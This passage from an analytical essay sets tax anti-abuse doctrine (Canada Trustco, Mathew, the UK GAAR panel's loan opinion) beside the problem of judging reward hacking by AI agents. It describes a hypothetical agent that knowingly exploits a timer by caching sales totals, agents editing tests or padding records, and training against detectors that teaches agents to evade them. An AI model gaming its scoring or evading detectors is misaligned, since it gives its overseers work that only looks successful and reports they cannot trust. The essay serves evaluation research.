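3. Maple Assets subleased the trailers to Transamerica, which had kept possession of them throughout. Transamerica paid all its rent in advance, and kept a benefit worth 3.35% of the price.
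4. Maple Assets deposited a sum equal to the loan with the Royal Bank. It used the rest, about $19 million, to fund the purchase of a government bond, which served as security for Canada Trustco.

The money the bank had lent was therefore back at the bank the same day. Maple Assets would use the deposit to pay its rent, and the rent would go straight to the bank to repay Canada Trustco's loan. The bond would pay $33.5 million in December 2005, more than the $24.9 million, including fees, that Canada Trustco had contributed.

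The company expected a pre-tax return of about $8.5 million over nine years, or roughly 3.4% a year on its contribution. The bond alone yielded about 6.5%, so an investor with no interest in the deduction would have done better to buy the bond. But the deduction was worth $31.2 million in 1997 alone, and the officer who recommended the deal wrote that it would shelter other lease income from tax. The deal only postponed the tax, because the company would have to add the deductions back to its income when it disposed of the trailers.

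Both sides accepted that the transaction brought a tax benefit and had no other primary purpose, so the judges had to decide only whether it abused the legislation.

The government argued that Canada Trustco had no real cost to deduct because its money was never at risk. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that "cost" in these provisions meant the price paid for the equipment. Parliament had said so where it wanted something other than the price to count, for example by adjusting the cost of equipment bought with government assistance. It had also written special rules for leased property but exempted property like these trailers. If "cost" meant money at risk, the deduction would vary with the degree of risk in each transaction, and taxpayers could not predict it.

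The judges also compared the transaction with an ordinary sale and leaseback, which everyone accepted as a proper use of the allowance. The trial judge had found the two sufficiently similar. Transamerica's use of its money reduced Canada Trustco's risk, but finance companies are expected to reduce risk. The House of Lords had treated the circular money in *Barclays Mercantile* in much the same way.

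The court accepted that the lack of a non-tax purpose can be part of the evidence of abuse, but held that it can never be enough alone. It gave the example of Canada's registered retirement savings plans, which Parliament wants people to use although they have no business purpose. Abuse must also be clear, and the taxpayer gets the benefit of any doubt.

The argument from Parliament's silence is persuasive because the statute was so detailed about risk and leasing elsewhere. It is less persuasive about what the allowance is for, since one could reasonably read a deduction for the cost of equipment as presupposing that somebody bears that cost. This disagreement is about what the statute means, so tracing the money more precisely would not resolve it.

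On the same day, the court decided a companion case, *Mathew*, against the taxpayers. According to Bennett Jones' *The Duke Lives Court Finally Rules on GAAR*, they had bought into a partnership that received most of a $52 million loss on a portfolio of mortgages, and claimed shares of the loss against their own income. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Kaulius et al. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2005), another name for the same case, that using the provisions to preserve an unrealised loss and sell it to an unrelated party was abusive. The taxpayers in both cases wanted deductions, but the results differed because the judges thought only one of the two sets of provisions allowed what the taxpayers had done.

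Under Canada's 2024 amendments, a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate misuse. This would give the government a better argument against the trailer lease today, but it might still lose if a court read "cost" the same way.

### Additional requirements in South Africa and Britain

A tax purpose is not enough in South Africa either. A business arrangement must also lack commercial substance, be carried out in an abnormal way, create rights or obligations that independent parties would not normally create, or misuse or abuse the tax legislation.

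This protects the ordinary saver, whose account is neither abnormal nor a misuse of the law. But of these features, only misuse directly concerns what the legislature wanted. A South African court could therefore disallow the deduction from a lease like Canada Trustco's because the lease lacked commercial substance, without deciding what the deduction was for.

Under section 207 of the *Finance Act 2013*, Britain's general anti-abuse rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, but only if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Tax Journal's *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (2012) explains that the repeated "reasonable" was meant to protect an arrangement that the judge personally considers unreasonable, provided that someone else could reasonably take the opposite view. The article doubts that the draft wording would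 achieve this.

A court must consider all the circumstances. HMRC's *Information about the general anti abuse rule* lists several, including whether the result fits the policy of the tax provisions, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement was intended to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions. HMRC must normally consult an independent panel before using the rule. According to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*, courts must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it.

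### The loan that moved to a subsidiary

The panel supported HMRC in every case it considered until an opinion of April 2022, which concerned a tax on companies controlled by a few people. If such a company lends money to one of its owners and the loan is still unpaid nine months after the company's year-end, the company has to pay tax on the loan. The tax discourages owners from taking money out as loans instead of taxable dividends or wages.

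Whiscombe (2022), in *Reasonable to avoid s 455, but is it an unreasonable charge?*, describes a majority shareholder of a holding company who owed it almost £10 million on 31 May 2016 and had to repay it by 28 February 2017. He repaid it a few days before the deadline with money borrowed from the holding company's subsidiary.

The owner's advisers admitted that the purpose was to avoid the tax. According to BKL's *Participator loans* (2022), they argued that nobody would have objected if he had borrowed from a bank, so the source of the money should not matter. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a bank loan would have replaced the group's money with outside money. The subsidiary's loan left him with £10 million of the group's money, which is what the charge was designed to discourage.

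The panel agreed that the arrangement "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the charge and tried to exploit a shortcoming in it, as Out-Law News (2022) reports. But it concluded that the owner and his companies had acted reasonably. The subsidiary had substantial assets of its own and lent at a commercial rate of interest, so the loan was not contrived. The new loan could also become taxable. Above all, the legislation had no provision for loans from other companies in a group, and the panel thought this gap too "big and obvious" for a general rule to fill.

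HMRC had argued that the drafters did not have such arrangements in mind. The taxpayer replied that anyone writing a company tax would think about groups. The panel in effect sided with the taxpayer, and its reasoning resembles the Canadian court's argument from silence. But the Canadian judges had found the trailer lease consistent with the purpose of the allowance, whereas the panel found that the loan defeated the purpose of the charge. In Canada, defeating a provision's underlying rationale amounts to abuse, so the panel's findings could well have led to the opposite result there.

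The outcome also depended on where HMRC drew the boundary of the arrangement, as in *Hart*. HMRC's notice ended with the transactions of February 2017. By the end of May, the owner's debt to the subsidiary had grown to £24 million. He later repaid it with a new loan from the holding company, which had borrowed the money from the subsidiary. The finance team wrote in emails about "cycling" the loan. The panel found no evidence that anyone had planned these later loans together with the earlier ones, so it left them out. Whiscombe suggests the later loans would have been a much better target for HMRC, and BKL thinks evidence of repeated recycling would probably have changed the result.

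### Similar actions by three agents

The distinction between purpose and abuse matters even more for AI agents. A company can do its business without saving tax, so a court learns something from finding that it acted to save tax. An agent is supposed to aim for a good score, because the designer used the score to describe the job.

Suppose three chains of shops each ask an agent to make their weekly sales report run faster, and a timer scores the result. Each agent saves the totals for past weeks in a file, changes the program to read that file instead of adding up the sales again, and runs the timer. The report now takes two seconds instead of forty minutes.

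| | What the chain wants | What the agent understood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain A** | Totals as they stood when each week closed | The same | An unexpected but welcome solution |
| **Chain B** | Totals corrected for later refunds | It knew about refunds, but also knew that the timer ignored them | An exploit |
| **Chain C** | Totals corrected for later refunds | It took "sales" to mean sales at the till, before refunds | An honest misreading |

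An evaluator has to know how chain A treats refunds to judge whether its agent's solution was acceptable. Even complete knowledge of the agent would not be enough. To tell apart the agents working for chains B and C, she needs evidence of what each understood, such as whether it had opened the refund policy before saving the totals.

A detector that knows nothing about the designer can therefore at best find conduct that is often unwanted. Chain C cannot use its result either, even though its agent was not trying to cheat. The chain has to correct the program in both cases, but it may want to retrain the agent that exploited the timer and only write a clearer instruction for the other.

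### Where to look for the designer's intent

Deciding whether an agent's conduct was abusive naturally starts with the text of the task. A direct prohibition, such as an instruction not to modify the tests, leaves little room for argument. The text can also permit conduct that looks suspicious, as one of the HackTrace prompts did.

Silence is harder to interpret. The Canadian judges could treat Parliament's silence about risk as deliberate because the same statute dealt with risk elsewhere. But someone who types a two-line instruction usually hasn't considered the alternatives. If she forbids the agent to edit the tests but doesn't mention copying the answers, it would be unwise to conclude that she is happy for it to do so.

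Hidden tests are useful evidence of what the designer wants because the designer wrote them before seeing the agent's solution. For example, a test that records a late refund and checks the old total would show that refunds matter. But hidden tests can be stricter than the designer's wishes. If one requires the report to keep its exact old layout, a better report may fail. An agent may also have no way of knowing about a requirement that appears only in a hidden test, so failing such a test is poor evidence that the agent ignored the designer's wishes.

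A user may reveal more when she corrects the agent, although the correction comes after the event. If she says she had already asked the agent to include refunds, the evaluator can check the original instruction. If she says she had never thought about refunds, she probably had no settled intention for the agent to violate. The correction also tests the agent, which should now change its approach if it honestly misread the task. However, as in the shutdown experiments, an agent that complies with a clear instruction may still have understood the earlier one.

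The government eventually corrected the British loan rule too, so that from 30 October 2024 owners who try to avoid the charge can no longer escape it by repaying the loan. HMRC had become aware of groups whose companies made and repaid loans in a chain, which let owners take out increasing amounts without tax (*Close company shareholders*, 2024). The change is good evidence that the government disliked the result, but it does not prove that the panel was wrong about the earlier law, because rule-makers also change rules that people have followed correctly.

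When the designer had no view about an unforeseen method, an evaluator could borrow the British test and show the record of the run to several reviewers with no stake in the result. If four of five call the solution unacceptable but the fifth has a sensible argument for it, the designer should probably clarify the task instead of labelling the run as gaming. That standard would let some exploits through. It suits decisions about blame better than decisions about whether to use the agent's work, because the designer can reject any work she doesn't want.

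### What planners do once they know the indicators

Tax planners can learn from a published indicator what to avoid. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) opinion is officially a guide to recognising arrangements that may not be abusive, but an adviser could use it as instructions. The adviser could tell clients that the lender should have its own money and charge a commercial rate of interest, and that they should not plan next year's loan in advance, or should at least keep any such plan out of writing.

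The history of the British loan charge shows planners and legislators responding to each other over several rounds:

| Rule | How owners could respond |
|---|---|
| The company pays tax on loans unpaid nine months after the year-end | Repay just before the deadline and borrow the money again soon afterwards |
| From 2013, the rules deny relief for certain repayments that the owner quickly borrows back | Repay with a loan from another company in the group |
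| From October 2024, an attempt to avoid the charge leaves the tax payable even after repayment | Not yet clear |

The 2013 rules made avoidance harder for an owner with only one company, but much less so for an owner with a cash-rich subsidiary. Until 2024, attempting avoidance also carried little risk, because a company caught by the legislation's separate anti-avoidance rule could still get relief once the owner repaid the loan.

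Planners can also respond to a test of commercial substance by adding some real risk, or a business reason, to a transaction they want for its tax result. The test can still work if enough taxpayers give up the transaction rather than take the risk. Daniel Shaviro, an American tax scholar, describes economic substance as a tool rather than an end in itself. The public gains nothing when a company takes a risk it doesn't want, so on this view the requirement is justified only if it deters enough avoidance to outweigh the burden on those who go ahead anyway. David Weisbach, another American scholar, stresses that tax planning produces nothing of value to society, which strengthens the case for rules that stop it.

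Suppose ten companies each have a scheme like Alder's, which saves 250,000 in tax and costs 50,000 in fees. A new rule allows the tax saving only if the company also holds a risky investment for a year. Taking that risk would be as bad as losing 260,000 for four of the companies and as bad as losing 120,000 for the other six.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using the scheme | 10 | 6 |
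| Tax lost by the state | 2,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Fees paid | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of unwanted risk | 0 | 720,000 |
| Fees and unwanted risk together | 500,000 | 1,020,000 |

The rule deters four companies and saves the state 1,000,000, but the total spent on fees and unwanted risk doubles. The revenue only moves from the companies to the state, so it is not itself a gain to the country, although it may let the state reduce another harmful tax. If all ten companies disliked the risk as much as the four that gave up, the scheme and its waste would disappear. If a bank found a way to hedge the risk for 10,000, all ten would carry on. Such a requirement therefore works best when the risk is hard to remove and most taxpayers strongly dislike it.

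Adding a feature to a transaction is less likely to satisfy a test based on the purpose of the tax provision. Taking extra risk would not obviously have helped the buyers of the mortgage losses in *Mathew*, because the objection was to selling the losses at all. But taxpayers find the result of such a test harder to predict, which is why the Canadian court insisted that abuse must be clear.

AI agents can adapt without anyone planning it. Baker and colleagues found that training against a detector can itself teach an agent to avoid detection. However, one of the penalties in the HackTrace experiments remained effective. An agent may also lose less by adapting than a company does. A company that takes on real risk can lose money, but an agent loses almost nothing by padding a record unless the developer also penalises length.

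Penalties based on indicators can also discourage work that the designer would welcome. An agent penalised for reaching answers suspiciously quickly might stop using the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and add them one at a time. If the designer can remove the advantage directly, for example by keeping the scoring tests where the agent cannot edit them, she doesn't have to work out the agent's purpose and avoids penalising honest shortcuts.
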